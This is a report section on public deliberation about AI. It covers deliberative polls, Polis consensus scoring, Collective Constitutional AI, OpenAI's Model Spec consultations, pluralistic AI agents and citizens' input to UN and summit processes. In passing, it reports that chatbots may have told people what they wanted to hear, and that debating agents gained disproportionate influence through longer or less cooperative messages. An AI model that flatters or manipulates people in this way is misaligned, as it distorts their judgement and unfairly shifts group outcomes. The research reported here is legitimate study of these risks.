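The percentages can mislead, because people who had no opinion at first often have one by the end. Support for government decisions rose by 7 points, but the share without an opinion fell by about the same amount. The average score barely changed, and chance could easily explain the difference. Changes in support can also understate a shift. Support for the proposal for always-on glasses fell by only 2 points, but opposition rose from 55% to 73% as fewer people chose the middle of the scale or had no opinion.

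These figures are differences between the surveys before and after the event. The lab also gave both surveys to a control group, but its report compares the two groups only before the event. They were similar then in age, sex, education and type of area, and in most opinions. This suggests that recruitment went well, but the figures may still include changes that would have happened anyway. The event probably caused most of the 1.3-point shift on workplaces and schools, since nothing obvious would have moved the whole country that far in a few weeks. It is much less certain that the event caused the smaller shifts.

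The share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced AI models) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate rose from 38% to 55%. The share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. This may not matter much for questions about glasses, but people who have to judge whether developers could lose control of an AI system would need some idea of how developers train it.

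The forum also asked about a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. The answers hardly differed from those about the present, and 83% still wanted to control when the glasses record. The lab takes this as a sign that people value control whatever the circumstances. The similarity could also arise if participants found the future hard to picture and fell back on their views about today. Some participants did raise new objections, such as a loss of critical thinking.

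### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

The National Deliberation on AI Policies, the October 2025 poll on Colorado's consumer law, compared its 202 national and 52 Colorado participants with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed the use of decision-making algorithms in employment, healthcare and housing. They also discussed what rights consumers should have, and how to divide legal responsibility between an algorithm's developer and the organisation that uses it.

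Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary of the exercise does not report how much opinions shifted, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate of how large a shift would have to be to be detectable. If people's answers varied about as much as they did in the wearables forum, an effect would have to exceed roughly 0.7 points on the 0-to-10 scale nationally to stand out from chance, and about 1.4 points in Colorado, which is more than any shift in the table above. Legislators could therefore learn something from the poll about Americans in general, but very little about how deliberation had changed minds in Colorado, whose law it was.

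The law was also unsettled. By March 2026 it had not taken effect, because the legislature had postponed it to June amid disagreements over how to implement it. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state's first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a group appointed by the governor then proposed a new framework, which needed another bill. A particular bill gives participants something concrete to deliberate on, but it may change before anyone can use the results.

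### When companies pay for the questions

*Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. The worry is that a company that pays for a poll can influence the result through the questions it helps to choose. In the wearables forum, participants could say whether users, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use AI glasses in public, or whether there should be no rules. The forum didn't include a proposal that companies stop selling glasses that record strangers. The invitation to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists "obstacles people face in adopting AI" among its subjects. That wording implies that reluctance is a problem to overcome, but for some people it may be a considered judgement.

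The organisers have safeguards. Outside reviewers vetted the briefing for the forum on AI agents. They included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American non-profit) and academics from two Indian institutions. With six companies involved, it is harder for any one of them to shape the agenda around its own product, though all six have an interest in agents. Meta also supports a group of independent researchers who are to evaluate the data from its forums and publish their findings.

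The lab also publishes results that a sponsor might dislike. After deliberation, 63% of the Americans in the wearables forum opposed letting companies decide how people use AI glasses in public, and 76% opposed it in private settings. This is good evidence that Meta did not simply buy agreement. Vetting is a weaker safeguard against a narrow agenda, because advisers who check that the briefing is fair to each proposal may not ask whether any proposals are missing.

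A fifth of the Americans in the wearables forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been thinking of the prompts that suggest neglected arguments, which the designers intended to balance the discussion.

People also tend to leave these events more positive about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in all ten, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating. The increase ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. The Norwegian poll, which wasn't one of Meta's forums, also made people more favourable to AI, so Meta's sponsorship may not explain the shift. Learning about particular uses may make AI less alarming. Participants may also have wanted to please their hosts, and the comparison doesn't subtract changes in control groups.

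Whatever the cause, the effect was smaller than the change in the wider climate. Among Americans the share who saw a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum. In late 2025 it rose from 38% to 47%, so the later participants ended up less positive than the earlier ones had been at the start. (The lab's report attributes the 2025 figures to the wearables forum in one place and to the Industry-Wide Forum in another.)

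Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, defends working with companies because the alternative is often worse: a small group of people deciding the rules for AI behaviour "behind closed doors" (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*). This is a strong argument for questions about how a product should work, since the company will decide anyway and may as well hear from the public first. It is much weaker for whether anyone should build superintelligence, because an AI company has an enormous stake in one answer. The lab hasn't held a large deliberation on that question. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants on the platform up to December 2025. Eleven have AI in their topic, including agents, health and legal aid, but none of the topics is superintelligence or the loss of human control.

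### Schools, and whether changes last

The lab also uses deliberation for teaching. In October 2023, 113 people took part in a national exercise for high schools on AI policies and the penalties for breaking them. In May 2024, students at three schools led a similar event for teachers on whether schools should block AI or let teachers and students work out what counts as appropriate use. It had two 75-minute discussions, each followed by questions to experts. The aim of deliberation in class is for students to understand people they disagree with, so a class doesn't have to represent the population. The platform can put students from distant schools in the same discussion. The results are weak evidence of what young people in general think of AI, since schools that sign up may be unusual.

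There is little evidence on whether the changes of mind measured in the AI polls last. In Meta's 2024 and 2025 forums, the control groups completed only the surveys before and after the event. Even if the lab contacted participants again a year later, it would have no later answers from the control groups to compare with theirs. The lab has said it will hold calls with participants from all the forums since 2022, but the purpose is to tell them what Meta did with their views.

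The best evidence on lasting effects comes from American politics. Fishkin and colleagues followed up the 2019 event America in One Room after about a year and found that participants still differed from the control group in their political engagement and in how they voted. Those participants met in person for a long weekend, so an hour or two online may well have a weaker lasting effect. Opinions about AI may also fade faster than opinions about taxes, because the technology people discussed will have changed within months.

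### Chatbots as a cheaper substitute

A conversation with a chatbot costs very little, whereas a deliberative poll, even online, needs a representative sample, a vetted briefing and a panel of experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations change people's views in the same direction as deliberation does. It used 65 proposals from four of the lab's American polls between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned chatbots and came from Meta's 2023 forum, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

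The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and surveyed them on one group of proposals. They randomly assigned three-quarters of them to discuss those proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The others talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and then everyone took the survey again. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift with the shift in the original deliberative poll.

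Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This was true of both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the political ones (p = 0.02), where p is the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance if there were no link. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or taking the survey twice doesn't explain it. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found GPT-5 less accurate and enjoyable than most of the others.

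The result is encouraging, but a low p-value shows only that a link probably exists, not that the shifts match closely or that a chatbot helps people reason as they would in a group. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that only the poll participants met people from the other party.

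This makes chatbots more promising as preparation for a discussion than as a replacement for one. The wearables forum offered participants a chatbot for preparation that could answer questions only from the vetted briefing, and over half of the American participants tried it. Organisers who let a general-purpose model do more would have to watch how it influences people. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI in deliberation.

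Any faults in the polls also affect the benchmark. If the briefing for Meta's 2023 forum leaned towards what Meta wanted, a model that moved people the same way would score well for sharing that bias. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing is completely neutral, and that a model could sometimes influence people for the better by moving them in the opposite direction from a poll. Their study can't show how a chatbot would affect views on the long-term future of AI. Its closest topic was a proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month, which the 2019 poll had treated as a question about benefits.

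## Public input into how AI models behave

Citizens' assemblies produce recommendations and deliberative polls produce survey results. It would be hard to train a chatbot on either, so some organisations have tried to collect the public's views in a form that can become rules for an AI model. These rules usually go into a written document that guides training, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

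### How Polis finds common ground

Much of this work borrows from Polis, an open-source web application that shows where a large group agrees. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The organiser sets a topic and can write a few statements to start with. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can submit short statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another, which limits trolling. In Taiwan, civic-technology volunteers answering a minister's call used Polis to work on rules for Uber, Airbnb and online alcohol sales.

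The software stores the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people with similar votes are close together, and divides them into two to five groups. The software uses only the votes, so a group may include people of different parties, ages or classes.

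To find statements that all the groups tend to support, Polis gives each statement a score:

score = product over groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and stop the first few votes from moving it too far. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

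Suppose two groups of 100 people all vote on a statement. If 60 people in each group agree, it scores 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36. If 90 agree in one group and 30 in the other, the total is still 120, but the score is 91/102 × 31/102, or about 0.27. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says on its page *Group Informed Consensus* that the purpose is to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even one small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against the statement.

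The score gives odd results when one group is much larger than another. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. The statement scores higher if everyone in the small group and 30 of the 70 in the large group agree than if 60% of each group agrees, though one would expect equal rates of agreement to score highest. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

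| Group sizes | Agreements | Overall support | Polis score | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 60 and 60 | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
| 100 and 100 | 90 and 30 | 60% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 70 and 30 | 42 and 18 | 60% | 0.35 | 60% |
| 70 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 60% | 0.42 | 43% |

This happens because multiplying the groups' shares amounts to counting pairs of supporters from different groups. Thirty supporters in each group make 900 pairs, while 42 in one and 18 in the other make 756. A statement that most of the larger group doesn't support can therefore outrank one that most of both groups support.

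Remesh, another platform, ranks statements by their support in the least supportive group, shown in the last column. That avoids the problem but ignores how much support there is elsewhere, so a statement with 60% in one group and 100% in the other only ties with one that has 60% in both. Blair and colleagues object that both platforms divide participants into groups in only one way. Their alternative assesses a statement by using each of the other statements to divide participants into supporters and opponents. The statement does well if it wins support on both sides of many of these divisions. In their tests, this method was also more stable than the Polis method when many votes were missing.

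*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) proposes a formula with adjustable settings. At one extreme, it measures overall agreement, and at the other, it counts only the least supportive group. Choosing the settings is a political decision, although it looks like a statistical one, because it determines how far a minority can block what most people want.

### Collective Constitutional AI

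In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic used Polis to have members of the public write a constitution for a language model. The Collective Intelligence Project called such exercises "alignment assemblies", although the participants voted on a website and never met.

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, suits public input because the rules are in plain English. The model produces two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution, and the developer uses these choices to train the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, considers this more transparent than training on ratings from paid workers, because anyone can read the principles and argue about them.

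*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, whose answers had caused problems in a pilot. That may have excluded many people, since only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, a rule meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

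Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

Polis found two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. The groups agreed on most things, and the median statement scored 0.70. Because agreement was so high in both groups, their unequal sizes probably made little difference to the result. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. They chose this threshold to keep the two constitutions comparable and the training reliable, and had no other reason to prefer 85% to 75% or 95%. They then merged similar statements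 and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of an issue. It also wanted answers that are easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on preventing bad behaviour. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while participants seem to have written almost everything themselves, apart from one principle that echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

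The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model did about as well as the standard one in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and in a test of general knowledge. It showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. That margin was equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

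The public model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less representative of Americans' opinions than the standard model's, by two or three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That would fit participants' request for an impartial model rather than one that shared their politics. The public model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

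These examples suggest that the constitution changed the model in the intended direction, but the study didn't directly measure how well the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Participants also didn't say what should happen when two principles conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. The training process left these trade-offs to the model.

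Anthropic used the public model for research and didn't release it as a product. But when it introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. So public input did reach a product, although one principle is a small part of what the participants wrote.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process more democratic than the usual approach but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. The Polis score partly addresses this objection by protecting a minority that votes as a bloc, but it gives no special protection to a minority spread across both groups, as disabled people probably were. Their interests did well here because other participants cared about them.

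The sample was also entirely American. The Collective Intelligence Project's later programme, Global Dialogues, covers many more countries and asks people about AI in repeated rounds. It publishes its findings but doesn't produce a constitution or a trained model, so its results become rules only if a developer adopts them.

### From OpenAI's grants to its Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding outside teams. Its programme "Democratic Inputs to AI", launched in May 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each, The Decoder reported. The teams built prototypes such as video deliberation tools and platforms for crowdsourced audits of AI models. Many found that public opinion changed often, so a single consultation could soon be out of date.

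Recruitment was a more basic problem. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more enthusiastic about how models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little access to digital technology. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, ran discussions in person as well as online, but speech-recognition software transcribed languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon poorly. A consultation that depends on AI tools may therefore miss the views of people for whom AI already works poorly.

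The grants produced methods and lessons, and OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to bring public views into its own models. OpenAI's event notice *Collective Alignment* describes the aim as a complete process, from collecting views to using them in training. The team's main exercise so far, reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

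Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and, without reading the Spec, ranked and commented on four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

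The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may have come from that training rather than from the Spec. Participants also judged only examples that OpenAI had picked. Someone might like most of those answers and still object to a rule in the Spec after reading it.

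OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The automated method missed things the researcher could infer, such as that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read responses from millions of people. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the proposals from either method matched what they meant.

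OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a news site, they accepted a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. They refused to allow political content tailored to individuals, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of mass targeting. That refusal is defensible, since a person comparing four answers to one prompt has little reason to think about what happens when millions of people make the same request. But a process that gave participants time to consider this might have changed their minds, and OpenAI would not have had to overrule them.

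According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements based on public input from this exercise. The notes don't show how much the models' behaviour changed as a result. The notes on three later updates, up to August 2026, describe new rules on teenagers, mental health and other subjects without mentioning public input. They are only summaries, though, so OpenAI may still have used it.

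In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria behind participants' preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains about 15,000 criteria for answering 986 prompts. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Some criteria contradict each other, so there is also a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. This version is easier to use but tends to favour the participants' dominant views.

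To check the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, some of them new to the study, to rank fresh answers to 140 prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. They are therefore a fair guide to the group's average preference but a poor guide to any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for comparing models and studying disagreement. They stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and they announce no change to any model.

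At least two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents on how their models should behave, which the public can read and criticise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers in November 2025. Meta has sponsored large deliberative polls, but without a published specification, outsiders can't easily check whether the results changed its rules.

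### AI agents that deliberate for people

Polis and OpenAI's surveys require little from each participant, but they leave out discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested whether AI agents could hold the discussion on people's behalf. Each "pluralistic agent" interviews a person about an issue and then argues for that person's views in a text discussion with other agents. Each agent writes one message per round, and a separate AI model drafts the group's policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

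The researchers first tried this with simulated people, who discussed rules for "swarms" of AI agents. They produced some interesting ideas, such as protecting agents that report others' bad behaviour, much as human whistleblowers are protected. But they agreed too readily, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. So the researchers gave them a harder task, dividing a fixed budget between four priorities. On AI and privacy, for instance, more money for limiting government surveillance meant less for ensuring that people consent to the use of their data.

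For the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the person debated with four AI agents that represented simulated people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the policy without any debate. This was the baseline.

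People liked direct discussion best, giving it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report in the abstract that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The agents and direct discussion didn't differ significantly on fairness.

The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, and it is the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. The effect sizes in the paper imply that the agents recovered about 58% of the gap between the baseline and direct participation when people compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in ratings given during the discussions. The agents beat the baseline on every measure.

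"Direct" also has a narrow meaning here, because the other four speakers were AI agents. The study didn't include a discussion among humans, so participants had to imagine one when the researchers asked them to compare it with the agents they had just tried. Their opinions split evenly.

The results on influence are more worrying. In 5,947 simulated debates, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents told to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, though less when agents exaggerated them. Agents that spoke later had an advantage, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared with four other companies' models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

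People who know how to instruct an agent, or who can pay for a better model, could therefore get more than their share of influence. Human debates already favour confident speakers, but an organiser can at least see who is dominating the room. Eighty per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. But they also had some reason to want a forceful agent, and one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, though they haven't tested whether this would make influence more equal.

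An agent also can't change its owner's mind in the way a discussion can. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after watching their agents. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it might be larger if people sent an agent to a hundred debates and watched none. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. Agents might be most useful on confidential matters, where a company could show them information it wouldn't show the public. The budgets in the study were hypothetical, so no company or government changed a policy because of them.

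### Whether the public can decide more than a model's manners

Critics can fairly object that these exercises let people influence how a model behaves but not whether a company should build it, or how fast. The organisers set that limit in advance. Anthropic asked participants to propose principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and would probably have removed a statement that nobody should build the chatbot as irrelevant. OpenAI's participants chose between answers from a model that already existed. The agents in the 2026 study could divide money between safety priorities but couldn't vote to stop development.

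The limit wouldn't matter much if companies presented the exercises as product research. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says collective alignment should "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. That is a lot to expect from a survey of 1,000 people whose advice the company can reject. The larger danger is that such language makes a company's decisions look more democratic than they are.

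One reply is that rules of behaviour increasingly cover what AI systems do as well as what they say. Rules for a chatbot that only talks mostly affect tone and content, but an AI agent that works for hours with access to email and bank accounts needs rules about when to ask permission and whom to obey. In 2023, moderators dropped the statement about reporting illegal activity because they considered it technically impossible, but it would now be a serious question for such an agent. The public could reasonably have a say in these questions, which bear directly on whether people stay in control of advanced AI. So far, though, companies have been least open to public input on the most important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority, and users and businesses can't override the rules at the top.

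There is also reason to doubt that a company's survey should decide whether to build superintelligence. A thousand people answering an online questionnaire have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, and a company that got the answer it wanted could claim a mandate. Governments have a better claim to decide, and some proposals would have citizens advise governments on the pace of AI development. This is a good defence of the companies' choice to ask more modest questions about model behaviour, but it means their consultations do not address whether to build superintelligence.

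The methods could handle larger questions. Taiwan used Polis to consult people on regulating whole industries, and a government could ask people to vote on statements about licensing or pausing AI development. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people would hear from different interests and then decide on behalf of everyone affected whether a developer may use their data to train generative AI, and on what conditions. Refusal could make some models harder to build, so the public would have some influence over which models companies develop as well as how those models behave. The proposal is a design exercise that nobody has tried. It would need a law obliging developers to respect a refusal, and developers in countries without such a law could carry on training.

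## Whether governments and summits act on what citizens say about AI

An AI company that consults the public can change its own model afterwards, but citizens who deliberate on public policy depend on someone else to act, often a minister or a group of negotiating governments. Uptake, the traceable effect of their work on a decision, is most likely when four conditions hold. First, a decision-maker commissions the exercise or agrees beforehand to receive the result. Second, the result arrives while the decision is still open. Third, the decision-maker must reply, ideally to each proposal and with reasons, because otherwise they can ignore the result without consequence. Fourth, someone checks months later whether officials have kept their promises.

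The discussions of generative AI in English schools met at least the first condition, because the Department for Education both commissioned them and was responsible for the standards they influenced. Tim Davies, research director of Connected by Data, reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that teachers ran the discussions from a toolkit over six weeks, and that students stressed the importance of keeping their relationships with teachers. Organisers who have tried to bring citizens into AI summits and the United Nations have started from a much weaker position.

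### The People's Panel of 2023

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023. Milltown Partners, a consultancy, ran a programme of events alongside it called the AI Fringe, and Connected by Data added a People's Panel on AI, with 11 members chosen by lottery. The members spent four days in London, where they questioned expert witnesses, followed webcasts from the summit and attended Fringe sessions. They also met researchers at a "Hopes and Fears Lab", where experts and members of the public have short, informal conversations. At a final "verdict" session, the panel presented seven recommendations. One, on helping workers through the transition to AI, covered training and taxes.

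The panel impressed many of the people who saw it. One attendee said listening to the members was humbling, and Milltown Partners gave the panel a section in its report on the Fringe. Any effect on policy is much harder to identify. Charities and research programmes, including the Mozilla Foundation, had paid for the panel, so no official had a duty to reply. Connected by Data wrote of a "ripple effect" on discussions about policymaking but named no decision that changed. At a follow-up event in March 2024, the organisers still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a challenge.

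The panel is better evidence of what citizens can do than of how governments will respond. Organisers designed and ran it in six weeks, and some members started with no knowledge of AI. But the Fringe had set out to discuss AI's current effects on society as well as existential harms, so the panel only partly tested whether citizens can advise on the long-term future. Connected by Data recommends that hosts of similar events budget for a citizens' review. It accepts that this would give the public a voice in policymaking but not the power to decide.

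### From the Paris consultation to a global coalition

In September 2024 Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five ways of involving citizens worldwide:

- Citizens could review a summit or a scientific report, as the People's Panel had done.
- An independent global assembly could deliberate on AI.
- Groups around the world could hold their own dialogues and pool the results.
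- Organisers could use technology to collect and combine the views of very large numbers of people.
- Existing deliberations on other subjects could add AI to their agendas.

Versions of several of these appeared around the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The French consultation platform Make.org ran a seven-week online exercise in autumn 2024 and published the results in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), titled after the question it had asked. The 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, about ten each. Make.org grouped similar proposals into ideas. It treated a proposal as popular if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if support was lower and more than 15% of votes were against.

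The question assumed that AI can serve the public good, but 14 proposals called for people to stop using it, an idea that divided voters. A more popular idea, drawn from 34 proposals, was to monitor the expansion of AI and keep it under human control, and the report included the phrase "control AI before it controls us". People can therefore raise concerns about loss of control without an organiser listing the topic. The idea won support in the vote here, whereas the Swiss assembly made no proposal about it. However, the participants had chosen to take part, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

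The organisers promised to analyse the results and submit them to the summit's working groups, but didn't promise that the groups would reply. Participants also supported reports on AI like those of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but governments had already agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 while people were still voting, so the panel wasn't a response to the results. Patel and Wilson (2025), arguing for a global assembly in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the summit had included "precious few" public voices.

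The École normale supérieure in Paris and Yale University organised a student assembly during the summit. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, written by two staff members of Missions Publiques, reports that the assembly produced concrete proposals for local and global action. The article doesn't mention a reply from any government. Students aren't a cross-section of the public, so officials could reasonably have treated the event as a demonstration of the method.

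The assembly was the first activity of Missions Publiques and Stanford's Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance. For 2025 and 2026 they planned a series of local dialogues and a worldwide deliberative poll, aiming to give citizens real influence over decisions. Three governments and more than 80 civil society groups and companies support the coalition, but none of this committed any government to act on the results. At the end of May 2026, Davies said the coalition was still planning the poll.

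The size of the project is probably not the only obstacle, since Missions Publiques had already involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries in an earlier project on the future of the internet. Davies told the UN that clear commitments to engage with citizens' deliberations would make it easier to raise money for them. Organisers may therefore be stuck, because funders want to know that someone will listen and governments see little reason to promise that before the deliberations have produced a result.

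### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has created a regular meeting on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

In the spring, Davies and the campaign for a Citizens' Track submitted requests for the UN's scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes, and for the Dialogue to name the questions that most needed public deliberation. Citizens' assemblies around the world could then discuss these questions and report back in 2027. They also proposed video links so that people deliberating at home could question experts in Geneva. The request that comes closest to a duty to reply is a longer-term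 one, under which the UN would track how public input had shaped its discussions and tell participants what had happened.

The campaign's white paper on the Citizens' Track on AI makes the same case to a wider audience. It asks leaders to create "docking points", meaning set places in a negotiation where they hear and consider the results of public deliberation. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global decisions, and practitioners to share good briefing materials. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported the launch alongside the Dialogue on 7 July.

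So far, the UN has mostly responded by giving campaigners access. They held a workshop at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, to plan how to connect the Track to the Dialogue and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva (Davies 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). They also exhibited more than 80 case studies at AI for Good, a large conference in the city. The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary in September. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the summary's recurring themes, but that term usually refers to organisations such as companies, charities and universities rather than citizens chosen by lottery.

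Even civil society organisations had trouble being heard. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five civil society coalitions, welcomed the Dialogue as a start but found that opportunities to engage directly with governments "remained limited". Participants at another Geneva event, which the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, concluded that international bodies had created places to talk without showing how anyone's input affected the outcome. A village assembly with no staff in Geneva would probably find it even harder to learn what became of its submission.

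The second Dialogue gives citizens a clearer decision to influence. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says these understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September. Public input would have to reach negotiators while they are still working on the text, which probably means before the Dialogue opens.

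The Citizens' Track hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute. But Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) reported at the end of July that the next steps had no dedicated budget. Davies was planning a small unit to run the work and looking for an organisation to host it. In September the Citizens' Track was still holding workshops, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for the assemblies. Even if hundreds of groups meet in time, they may recruit and brief people very differently, which would make their conclusions hard to combine. Davies is considering a common data standard for describing each process and its results, which would at least let negotiators see how each group had worked.

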